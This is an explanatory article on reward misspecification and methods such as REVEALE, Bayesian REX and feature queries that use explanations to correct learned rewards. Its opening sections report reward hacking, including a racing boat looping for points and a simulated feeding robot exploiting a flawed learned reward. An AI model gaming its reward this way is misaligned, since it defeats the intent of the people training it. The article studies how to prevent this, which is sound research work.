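# Using explanations to align an AI system's reward with a human's intended objective

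## Why can a reward miss what a person meant, and what could an explanation add?

A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or response of an AI system, and training adjusts the system to make this number as large as possible. The intended objective is what the person training the system wants it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. When pursuing the reward leads to behaviour that the person did not intend, researchers call the reward misspecified. Some proposed remedies use explanations. Either the system explains what its reward depends on and a person corrects it, or the person explains a judgement and the system learns from the reason.

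### Where rewards come from

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model) repeatedly takes actions, each of which leads from one state to a new one. The resulting sequence of states, with or without the actions, is called a trajectory, and its reward is the sum of the rewards along it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that text generation fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word, so adding "is" to "The color of the sky" gives the new state "The color of the sky is". This defines everything except the reward, because text generation has no built-in measure of whether an answer was helpful.

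The most direct way to specify a reward is to write one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player scores by hitting targets along the route and earns nothing directly for progress around the course. The company had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but the boat it trained looped in place and collected points. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving the intended objective, or while harming it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) discusses the boat along with a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust in order to collect it again.

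In the main example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. The reward works everywhere she tries it. Then the robot meets lava, for which her reward has no sensible value, and drives in. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on every lawn and dirt path she tested, so Alice could not have told the two apart by testing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants, and that a robot should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

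When nobody can write a satisfactory reward, researchers infer one from human data, a practice called reward learning. Inverse reinforcement learning does this from demonstrations, by looking for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. The central difficulty, which Ng and Russell named degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with heuristics, favouring rewards that separate the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives, but the chosen reward is not guaranteed to be the demonstrator's. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that even perfect information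 about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task, and few people can steer a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had contractors watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one, while a neural network fitted a reward to their picks. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which a reward seems hard to write by hand.

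The link between picks and rewards is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the summed rewards of two trajectories, then

P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose a candidate reward gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the formula predicts a preference for A with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Totals of 5 and 1 would give 0.98. Totals of 102 and 101 would still give 0.73, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo points in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the reward means adjusting it until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. If the person had picked B in the first case, the formula would have given that choice a probability of only 0.27, and training would have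 lowered A's total relative to B's.

The most common kind of reward model, a network trained to score a language model's responses, is based on the same formula. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers typically add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single score, then train it on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

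### The car and the dogs

The formula has no term for why the person preferred A. Any reward that ranks the pairs correctly satisfies it, and there are usually many. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) introduces its REVEALE framework with the example of a self-driving car that learns from recorded trips. In the recordings, the driver always stops when a person crosses the street with dogs. Dogs seldom walk alone, so the recordings contain no lone dog. Four reward functions fit this data equally well, and each gives the same penalty for failing to stop in the recorded scene.

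| The reward favours stopping for | Person with dogs (in the data) | Dog alone (not in the data) | Plastic bag (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| people, whether or not they have dogs | stops | drives on | drives on |
| people and dogs together | stops | drives on | drives on |
| people or dogs (the intended objective) | stops | stops | drives on |
| any object | stops | stops | stops |

Reward ambiguity is the size of the set of reward functions that fit all the human data collected so far. Here it is four. In realistic cases, where a reward has continuous weights, it is the volume of the region of weights for which every higher-ranked trajectory earns more than its lower-ranked partner. The data don't determine which reward function in the set the car ends up with.

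The problem here comes from a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the preferred outcome that holds in the training data but not in general. A feature is any describable property a reward may depend on, such as "dog present". In the recordings a dog always appears with a person, so "person and dog together" predicts stopping exactly as well as "dog". A road test with a lone dog would expose two of the wrong rewards. It would not expose the one that favours stopping for any object, because that reward correctly favours stopping for the dog, even though it also favours stopping for litter.

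More recordings from the same streets do not help, because all four rewards predict the same verdict on every scene with a person and dogs, so these scenes cannot rule out any of them. Mahmud and colleagues tested the effect of more data in small simulated worlds by raising the number of trajectories from 2 to 2,048 and measuring how well the learned reward ranked trajectories in new situations. Accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories for a simple linear method and at 1,024 for a neural network.

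Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, report a similar result for a simulated robot arm meant to pick up the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red. On test pairs with the colours swapped, a reward fitted to comparisons alone ranked 57% of pairs correctly after 200 comparisons per task and 69% after 2,000, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers built the correlation into both experiments, so the results show how the failure works but are little evidence of how often it occurs.

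*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learned reward can predict preferences accurately and still train a robot badly, even when no one has planted an obvious misleading cue. Tien, He and colleagues fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. The labels came from the true reward, so human error could not have caused the failures. In a task where a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, the learned reward agreed with 97.6% of held-out comparisons, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In a task of scratching an itch, the agreement was 92.8%, and the success rates were 1% with the learned reward and 97% with the true one.

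In the feeding task, nearly all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward came to depend on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. As a result, a spoon that had travelled past the mouth towards the back of the head scored better than one that delivered food. The learned reward was 277 for the failing robot's behaviour and 124 for the properly trained robot's, so the training algorithm had succeeded in finding behaviour that the learned reward scored highly. Tien and colleagues selected these tasks because they show the fault, so the results again don't show how often it occurs.

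The car meets its lone dog by accident, but training drove the feeding robot to the states where the learned reward was too high, because those states gave the highest reward. Optimisation itself produces a distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met afterwards. In language models, features such as response length and style can play the same role as the dog's owner in the car example. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats both as factors with no causal effect on the true reward, and traces reward hacking to reward models that nonetheless respond to them.

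Some reward ambiguity is harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that several rewards can fit even an infinite supply of demonstrations or comparisons, but note that this matters only if those rewards lead to different outcomes. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Neither does assigning a number to each state and, at every step, adding the number of the state the agent enters (discounted, if later rewards count for less) and subtracting the number of the state it leaves. These terms cancel along a trajectory except at its ends, and the ranking of ways to behave from a given start stays the same. A method therefore only has to rule out rewards that would lead to different behaviour in ways that matter, rather than narrow the set to a single reward.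 *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the failure to pin down the reward the primary obstacle to wider use of reward learning.

### What a reason carries that a verdict does not

Hwang and colleagues observe that a comparison between two options carries at most one bit of information. When all the surviving rewards predict the same pick, the comparison doesn't help to choose among them. An explanation can help by identifying the feature on which the pick depends. If the driver adds "a dog alone would have been enough, and a plastic bag would not", only one of the four rewards remains. This provides two bits of information without a test that puts a real dog on a road.

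Even a true and sincere reason can leave most of the ambiguity, depending on its wording. "I stopped because there was a dog" rules out only the reward that ignores dogs. The other three remain possible because each depends on the dog in some way, whether as a companion, as a dog or as an object.

Better-chosen data can sometimes show what a person meant without a verbal explanation. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) considers a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have intended any of these. In simulation, with a cup beside the laptop, none of the paper's models learned from such drags that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one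 of the models learned something close to the intended feature. They generated these edits themselves, knowing which object mattered. Otherwise, someone has to suspect the right object and be able to move it, which is much harder in traffic than on a table top.

Explanations can go in two directions. In one, the system explains its reward, often with a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its influence on the reward in a particular case. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), return to the car and suppose that it has learned the reward for people and dogs together. Asked about a dog with its owner, the car reports an attribution of 0.5 for the combination, 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs and 0.1 for objects in general. The numbers are invented, but they show why attributions are appealing.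 From a scene in the data, a person can see that dogs count for little by themselves, and can foresee trouble in a scene outside the data.

A person can also explain a preference or correction to the system. This explanation is called a rationale, such as "because it picks up the large box". The system then has to turn the rationale into a constraint on its reward, so that the reward depends on the box's size and not its colour. Tien and colleagues had already suggested asking people, where possible, which features are spurious. Removing irrelevant features from the input had greatly improved one of their robots, a simulated arm that had learned to spin in place instead of reaching for a target.

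Explanations in either direction can help detect a wrong reward or correct it, but detecting the error does not correct it. A person who rejects the car's attribution shows that the reward is wrong, but the car still needs to learn which of the remaining candidates to adopt. Mahmud and colleagues note that earlier methods for verifying a system's values only detect such errors. To correct the reward, the system must learn from the person's response, such as a ranking of alternative explanations or a statement of the proper one. A person's rationale is usually used directly for correction, but it can also reveal an error when it conflicts with what the system reports about its own reward. This all assumes that the system's explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the reward function responds to, and that the person is not mistaken about the system, the task or their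 own goal.

A corrected reward succeeds if it leads to the intended behaviour in situations absent from the data, such as the car stopping for the lone dog and driving on past the plastic bag. High agreement with held-out comparisons is a poor guide to this, since a feeding robot reached 97.6% agreement and still aimed for the back of the head. Requiring exact recovery of the true reward would be too strict, because infinitely many rewards lead to the same behaviour. A person's approval of the explanation is even weaker evidence than high agreement, because the explanation may be plausible for a scene in the data while the reward fails outside the data.

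## How can a person correct a reward by judging the system's explanations?

The REVEALE framework of Mahmud and colleagues uses a person's judgements of explanations to correct the reward, without needing new trajectories. The system explains its learned reward in a situation from the training data, and the person approves or rejects the explanation. Each rejection leads to further feedback, which narrows the set of candidate rewards.

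### From ranked trajectories to an explanation

REVEALE starts from pairs of trajectories in which one ranks above the other. Neither has to be a good performance. Instead of fitting a single reward to these pairs, the system works out how probable each candidate reward is, using a method called Bayesian REX that Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, developed. Bayes' rule gives

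P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

Here D is the set of ranked pairs, P(R) is the probability of reward R before any data, and ∝ means "proportional to". P(D | R) is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities for every pair. The only addition to the formula is a number β, which multiplies each trajectory's total reward and expresses confidence in the rankings. When β is very large, a candidate reward that contradicts even one ranking has a probability close to zero.

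The method samples rewards because nobody can list every possible one. A program starts from one set of weights, proposes a random change, and accepts or rejects it based on how it affects the probability. Over many steps, the program visits each region of weights roughly in proportion to that region's probability. Earlier Bayesian methods were slow because they had to find the best behaviour under every proposed reward. Bayesian REX only adds up rewards along trajectories it already has. Brown and colleagues fixed a neural network's features in advance and varied only the weights that combine them, which let them draw 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop for rewards learned from Atari games.

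The most probable reward then goes to the person for testing. The person picks some states from the training data, or the system picks them at random, and the query for each is "explain the reward at this state". The answer gives the reward's value there and a feature attribution, for which Mahmud and colleagues compare three methods:

- The gradient states how fast the reward changes when one feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If "dog present" lowers the reward by 2 per unit, its gradient is −2.
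- A saliency map, as Mahmud and colleagues define it, is the absolute value of the gradient, so the same feature gets 2.
- LIME samples many states near the one in question, fits a weighted sum of the features to their rewards, and reports the weights.

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s), where φ₁ to φ_d are the values of the d features in state s. Its gradient is the list of weights, and LIME returns the same list. The weights are the same in every state, so it makes no difference which state the person asks about.

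When the reward is a neural network, the attribution changes from state to state, and each one describes the reward only near that state. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied gradients to learned rewards and recommends using saliency maps to form hypotheses about the reward and hand-made counterfactual inputs to test them. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) generates counterfactuals automatically.

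The car example shows how a correct local explanation can mislead. Let p and d equal 1 when a pedestrian or a dog is present and 0 otherwise, and consider two rewards for driving on:

- −2pd penalises the car only if both are present.
- −2(p + d − pd) penalises it if either is present, as the driver intended.

Both rewards give −2 in the recorded scene, where p = d = 1. The gradient there is (−2, −2) for the first reward and (0, 0) for the second, because once a pedestrian is present, the dog adds no further penalty. A person who thinks that pedestrians and dogs should both count would probably prefer the first explanation, which belongs to the wrong reward. LIME doesn't help if it weights the four combinations of p and d equally, because it then returns (−1, −1) for both rewards. Mahmud and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulated version of the car by making "human and dog together"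 a separate feature, which keeps the reward linear, but whoever designs the features has to think of that combination beforehand.

### Approval, ranking and update

If the person approves an explanation, the system stores it as the correct one for that state. If the person rejects it, they can supply the correct attribution themselves, but Mahmud and colleagues consider it more realistic to have them rank explanations. The system draws another reward from its current distribution and explains that one too, and the person chooses which of the two explanations is closer to the right reasoning. If they can't tell, the system can offer more alternatives.

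The accumulated feedback, C, enters Bayes' rule as a further factor:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R)

For linear rewards this factor is all or nothing. Write E(R) for the explanation that reward R would produce at the state in question. A candidate R keeps its probability only if it satisfies every one of these constraints, and otherwise drops to zero:

- distance(E\*, E(R)) = 0, for each explanation E\* that the person supplied or approved
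- distance(E₁, E(R)) < distance(E₂, E(R)), for each pair in which the person ranked E₁ above E₂

The remaining rewards keep their relative probabilities. The procedure tests the most probable one in the next round and stops when a reward passes all the tests.

When human feedback is treated as a hard constraint, one mistaken ranking can permanently eliminate the intended reward. A careless approval does even more damage when the reward is linear and the explanation is a gradient, because approving a nearly correct explanation locks in weights that are slightly wrong.

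Searching for a neural network that satisfies such constraints takes too much computation, so Mahmud and colleagues replace them with a penalty. Training a network means reducing a number called the loss, and here the loss has two terms:

total loss = trajectory loss + λ × explanation loss

The trajectory loss is large when the network contradicts the ranked trajectories. For an explanation that the person supplied, the explanation loss is the distance between it and the network's own. For a ranked pair it is

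−log [ e^(−αD₁) / (e^(−αD₁) + e^(−αD₂)) ]

where D₁ is the distance from the network's explanation to the preferred one, D₂ is the distance to the other, and α controls how sharply the difference counts. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with closeness in place of reward, so training pulls the network's explanation towards the preferred one. A mistaken ranking now pulls in the wrong direction without eliminating anything. Setting λ to zero returns the method to learning from trajectories alone.

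### A worked case with two features

Suppose the reward for driving on includes a pedestrian weight when a pedestrian is present, plus a dog weight when a dog is present. Pedestrians and dogs always appear together in the data, so only the sum of the two weights matters there. The person intends the weights (−1, −1), but (−2, 0) and (0, −2) also sum to −2 and fit the data equally well.

The system explains one candidate as (−2, 0), and the person rejects it. The system then explains another candidate as (−0.5, −1.5). Neither explanation matches the person's own weights, but the person can say which is closer. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of weights that point in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. The person's weights have a similarity of 0.89 to (−0.5, −1.5) and 0.71 to (−2, 0), so the second explanation is closer. The system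 then keeps only the candidates that are consistent with that ranking.

| Candidate weights (pedestrian, dog) | Similarity to (−0.5, −1.5) | Similarity to (−2, 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0), pedestrians only | 0.32 | 1.00 | removed |
| (0, −2), dogs only | 0.95 | 0.00 | stays |
| (−1, −1), both (intended) | 0.89 | 0.71 | stays |

The ranking rules out the pedestrian-only reward but not the dog-only reward, because the preferred explanation emphasized the dog. A car that learned the dog-only reward would stop for a lone dog but drive on towards a lone pedestrian. Any two weights that add up to −2 fit the data, and some that also agree with the ranking are even worse. For example, (1, −3) rewards the car for driving on towards a lone pedestrian.

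A second pair can fix this. If the person ranks (−1.5, −0.5) above (0, −2), this rules out both the dog-only reward and (1, −3). Among the weights that add up to −2, only those with a pedestrian weight between about −1.16 and −0.84 remain, and all of them penalise driving on towards a lone pedestrian or a lone dog. The person's judgements about a familiar scene therefore determine the behaviour in both unfamiliar scenes, provided the person ranks accurately and the system happens to offer a useful second pair.

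### What the four propositions establish

Mahmud and colleagues prove four propositions about this procedure. The first is that if the rankings of trajectories contain no errors and the system trusts them completely, it can only return a reward that agrees with all of them and passes all the tests. This follows almost directly from the constraints, which give every other reward a probability of zero. The proposition guarantees only that the reward is consistent with the feedback. After one ranking in the worked case, the dog-only reward was consistent with everything the person had said.

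According to the second proposition, a single perfect gradient explanation from the person removes all ambiguity from a linear reward. This is true because the gradient of a linear reward is its weight vector. But to give that explanation, the person has to write down the correct weight of every feature, which amounts to writing the reward by hand. Reward learning exists because people often do that badly. Mahmud and colleagues present perfect gradient feedback as the ideal case and expect it to be hard to collect outside simple domains.

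The third proposition concerns ranked pairs of gradient explanations, and it promises fast progress. Each ranking draws a plane through the space of possible weights and discards everything on one side. If each plane removes half of the remaining wrong rewards on average, k rankings leave a fraction of 1/2ᵏ, and removing x% of the ambiguity takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

For 99% the formula gives 6.6, so seven pairs are enough and leave about 0.8%.

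The halving comes from a proof about ranked trajectories in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). Their proof draws the planes at random, which they describe as infeasible in practice. Mahmud and colleagues note that their own version needs the explanations to be random vectors, an assumption that may not hold. The system takes its explanations from rewards that already fit the same trajectories, so the explanations are unlikely to be spread evenly in all directions.

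Random explanations would not quite be enough for the result either, because Brown and colleagues also assume that all wrong rewards are equally likely to be eliminated. But a random plane separates two weight vectors with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Each random ranking therefore has an even chance of eliminating a wrong reward at right angles to the intended one. The pedestrian-only reward (−2, 0) is only 45 degrees from (−1, −1), so each ranking eliminates it with probability 0.25, and it survives seven of them 13% of the time. Wrong rewards close to the intended one are the most likely to survive, and they can still be dangerous, as the lone dog example shows.

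The fourth proposition concerns saliency maps. One perfect saliency map gives the size of every weight but not its sign, so up to 2ᵈ candidates remain for a reward with d features. The ranked trajectories can exclude some of them, though often not the harmful ones. Suppose the person intends a weight of −2 for pedestrians and −1 for dogs. The correct saliency map is (2, 1), but a reward with weights (−2, 1) produces the same map. That reward penalises driving on when both are present, as the ranked trajectories require, but rewards driving on when only a dog is on the road.

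### Results in five simulated worlds

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated domains, each with a trap in its training data:

- In WaterWorld, water always lies at the same grid positions, so an agent can learn to avoid the positions instead of the water.
- DogWalk is the car example.
- LavaLand has terrain that never appears in training, as in the example of Alice's robot.
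- In AVNav, a route-planning task, roads with good mobile reception also tend to have bad accident records.
- In CoinRush, coins and enemies always have fixed colours, which can change in the test worlds.

The first three use linear rewards, and the last two use a four-layer neural network. The researchers repeated every experiment with 60 random seeds and generated new training data for each. They fixed the number of trajectories at the point where adding more no longer helped, and varied the number of explanations from 2 to 512. Accuracy peaked at 64 explanations for linear rewards and 256 for networks. The halving formula suggests that seven explanations would remove 99% of the ambiguity, which is far fewer than 64, but ambiguity and accuracy are different measures.

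The table shows the average true reward that agents earned in the test worlds. Higher is better, and the last row gives the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Source of the learned reward | WaterWorld | DogWalk | LavaLand | AVNav | CoinRush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked trajectories only | −6.33 | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.20 | 0.00 |
| With ranked gradients | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.41 | 29.11 |
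| With ranked LIME explanations | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −5.07 | 29.34 |
| With ranked saliency maps | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.51 | 28.57 |
| With exact saliency maps | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.94 | 28.34 |
| True reward | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

With ranked gradients, the agents reached the best possible score, or very near it, in four domains and closed about two thirds of the gap in AVNav. LIME necessarily did equally well for linear rewards, but it did worse in AVNav. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to LIME's reliance on many neighbouring states, because an imprecise ranking spreads error to all of them.

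In DogWalk, saliency feedback scored −15.6, much worse than the −4.19 with no feedback. Exact saliency maps gave the same score as ranked ones, so better judgement by the person would not have helped. The maps correctly showed that dogs mattered, but not whether the reward should rise or fall when a dog was present. Perhaps the feedback did harm because it forces a large weight onto the dog feature and leaves the sign to chance, whereas a reward learned from trajectories alone may give lone dogs little weight either way. In WaterWorld, where the only question was which feature mattered, saliency maps worked perfectly.

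Average scores can hide rare failures, so Mahmud and colleagues also counted how often the agents entered water, drove into lava or hit a person or dog. Rewards learned from trajectories alone failed in all three domains. With ranked gradients or LIME, the agents avoided the danger in WaterWorld and LavaLand but still hit a person or dog 11% of the time in DogWalk. That rate is hard to reconcile with the average score of −2.01 in DogWalk, because the best possible score is −2.00 and each collision carries a large penalty.

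*REVEALE* (2023), an earlier workshop paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, tested the same five domains with somewhat different settings. Saliency maps also lowered the score in DogWalk there, to −13.5 from −6.10 without feedback. In CoinRush, however, the score was 33.3 of a possible 35 with trajectories alone and slightly lower, at 32.0, with ranked LIME explanations. The large CoinRush gain in the later table therefore depends on how the researchers set up the task.

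Neither paper reports any human participants. People would have had to make about 127,000 judgements for the later paper, which used 64 or 256 rankings per run, 60 seeds, five domains and three kinds of explanation. The feedback almost certainly came from a program that knew the true reward and compared explanations by the same distance measure as the learning system. The experiments therefore show what perfectly accurate feedback can achieve, but they don't test whether real people can judge such explanations. In their 2024 paper, Mahmud and colleagues allow the judge to be an automated function and leave guarantees that account for the judge's accuracy to future work.

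The comparison with trajectories alone also favours the explanations, because that baseline received no additional feedback. A fairer baseline would have asked the same judge to rank a few invented trajectories, such as one with a lone dog. This might have worked just as well, but REVEALE's main advantage is that nobody has to think of such cases in advance. *Tell me why* (2024), which describes a rival method, notes two further limits. The person must be able to understand the features, which excludes rewards computed from raw pixels, and the learning happens offline, from a fixed set of trajectories.

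### Detecting a wrong reward without correcting it

A person may only need to know whether a finished system is safe to use. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, designed tests for this purpose and compared them to a driving test. A robot passes if every way of behaving that is best under its own reward is also best under the person's. It can therefore pass even if the two rewards differ, as long as the differences never affect behaviour.

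In the simplest version, the tester knows their own reward and can read the robot's weights, w′. Both rewards must be linear in the same features, and the robot must act optimally for its own reward. For every state, the tester takes a best action and a worse one and subtracts the feature totals that follow the worse action from those that follow the best. These differences form the rows of a table, Δ, and the robot passes if

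Δw′ > 0

which means that every row, multiplied by the robot's weights, gives a positive number.

In the two-feature car example, stopping is best when a lone dog is ahead, and the feature difference between stopping and driving on is (0, −1). With a lone pedestrian ahead, stopping is also best, and the difference is (−1, 0). The pedestrian-only weights (−2, 0) score 0 in the dog scene and fail, because a robot indifferent between stopping and driving on may do either. The dog-only weights fail in the pedestrian scene. The intended weights (−1, −1) score 1 in both scenes and pass. The weights (−3, −1) also pass. REVEALE would try to distinguish these last two sets of weights, even though they lead to the same decisions in both scenes.

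If the tester can't read the weights, they can recover them by asking the robot for its reward in at most as many states as there are features. Alternatively, they can ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers. In one grid world with an island, two such questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester can only observe actions, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment, since a robot that acts at random may choose correctly every time the tester observes it.

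People seldom know their reward as a formula, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences in a simulated driving task. When a simulated human gave the preferences, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

A robot that fails the test has a wrong reward, but the method does not choose a better one. Verification can take little effort because it answers a yes-or-no question instead of searching for the right weights. Mahmud and colleagues also criticize these tests for checking only situations that occur in training. This applies to the main tests, whose rows come from the states of one environment. However, Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify approximate alignment across every environment with the same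 states and reward, even if actions and their consequences differ. This requires a tester who can construct any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, which is possible in some simulations but rarely on a real road.

### Explaining what the system is unsure of

REVEALE's explanations describe what a reward depends on. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead names the features it is unsure about, and the person responds with new demonstrations. In the paper's example, a robot learns to carry a coffee cup across a table. Its teacher keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, either because the distance doesn't matter or because the teacher is focused on the cup.

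In their model, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + β_kθ_kφ_k(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. When βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ gives the same probability, so the demonstrations carry no information about that preference. The robot looks for such features by their spread. A feature that the teacher controls stays similar from one demonstration to the next, and a neglected one varies widely. Simulations show how much spread to expect in each case, and a language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then states that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that attend to it. During learning, the new demonstrations count heavily for the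 named feature and the old ones for the rest.

Merker and colleagues tested this on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations after a bare request, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The quality of the learned reward, measured as a share of the range between the worst and best test trajectories, rose by 0.021 after explanations. It fell by 0.018 after bare requests and by 0.016 after watching. The gain was small and depended on the special weighting, without which the demonstrations that followed explanations lowered quality by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Much of the explanation's value therefore came from giving the learning system information about what the person had attended to.

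The explanations in this study were designed to always name the right feature, and the researchers had told participants all four objectives beforehand. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when the robot asks about the wrong feature. Participants who watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn, so such failures can be hard to diagnose from behaviour alone.

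## What does the system learn when a person names the features behind a judgement?

The explanations so far have come from the system, but a person can also supply them. The simplest way is to pick from a list of features that the system already uses. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) took this idea from earlier work on training classifiers and applied it to reward learning.

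### Asking which feature mattered

Basu and colleagues' system shows a person two trajectories of a simulated car and asks which one they prefer. It then asks a feature query: which feature is most responsible for the difference? The reward is a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. Write θ_f for the weight of feature f, and D_f for the difference between the two trajectories' totals for that feature. The system assumes that

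P(person names f) = e^(β|θ_f D_f|) / (sum of e^(β|θ_i D_i|) over all features i)

People therefore tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward between the two trajectories, and β measures how reliably they do so. They may not name a feature that matters a great deal to them if the trajectories barely differ in it.

In the example of the car with the dogs, the comparison alone cannot separate the pedestrian-only reward, with weights (−2, 0), from the dog-only reward (0, −2) or the intended reward (−1, −1), but the feature the person names can help to. With β = 1 and a difference of 1 in each feature, the probability that the person names the dog is 0.12 under the pedestrian-only reward, 0.88 under the dog-only reward and 0.50 under the intended one. The answer "dog" therefore favours the dog-only reward, which is the wrong one. If the person names the pedestrian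 next time, the intended reward becomes the most likely, because it gives this pair of answers a probability of 0.25 and each of the others gives it about 0.10. But a person who cares about both and says "dog" every time, out of habit, will lead the system to infer that pedestrians don't matter.

The formula works only for linear rewards because it needs a separate contribution from each feature. A reward such as −2pd penalises the car only when a pedestrian and a dog are both present, so neither feature has a separate contribution.

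Basu and colleagues simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights and allowed up to 40 queries. Adding feature queries gave the true weights a higher probability and produced driving that lost less true reward, whether the simulated answers were perfect or noisy. The noise levels came from a pilot with a few real people, who made more consistent comparisons when a feature query followed (β of 5.65, against 1.6 without). Basu and colleagues suggest that this may be because their program picks pairs that differ in only a few features, which are easier to judge. Letting simulated users answer "I don't know" when several features contributed about equally also helped. However, the program learned much less when it factored in the chance of these skipped answers while choosing queries.

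Ten students then answered 20 queries of each kind and chose between the two resulting cars in ten new situations. They picked the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time. These choices are the only available measure of the two methods, because nobody knows the students' true rewards. Each feature query contained two questions, so some of the method's advantage may come from asking more questions.

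In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot rather than the person names a neglected feature, as in the researchers' earlier study, but the person now compares two trajectories with that feature in mind instead of giving new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, naming the feature significantly improved the learned reward and reduced the participants' workload, although the researchers had given the robot the correct feature to name. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and the simulations suggest that this is a real problem. When the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, the learned reward improved over the first few comparisons focused on it and then got worse, because an answer about one feature doesn't show how to balance it against the rest.

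### Reading meaning into what the person leaves out

When a person names the features behind a judgement, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, treat a feature's absence from the explanation as evidence that it did not matter. Linguists use "pragmatic" to describe what a listener infers beyond the literal words.

In their main task, a person chooses between two mushrooms, says which mushroom is better on each feature, such as colour or smell, and describes in words which features decided the choice. The first two kinds of answer enter a joint loss:

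total loss = (1 − b) × example loss + b × feature loss

The example loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which is small when the chosen mushroom has the higher total reward. The feature loss applies the same formula to one feature at a time, and is small when the reward for each feature ranks the two values as the person did. The number b sets the balance between the two losses, and 0.5 worked best. Suppose someone picks a mushroom for its colour in spite of its smell. Training on the comparison alone raises the reward for both, while the feature answers raise the reward for that colour and lower it for that smell. Like the method of Basu and colleagues, this one requires the reward to be a sum over features.

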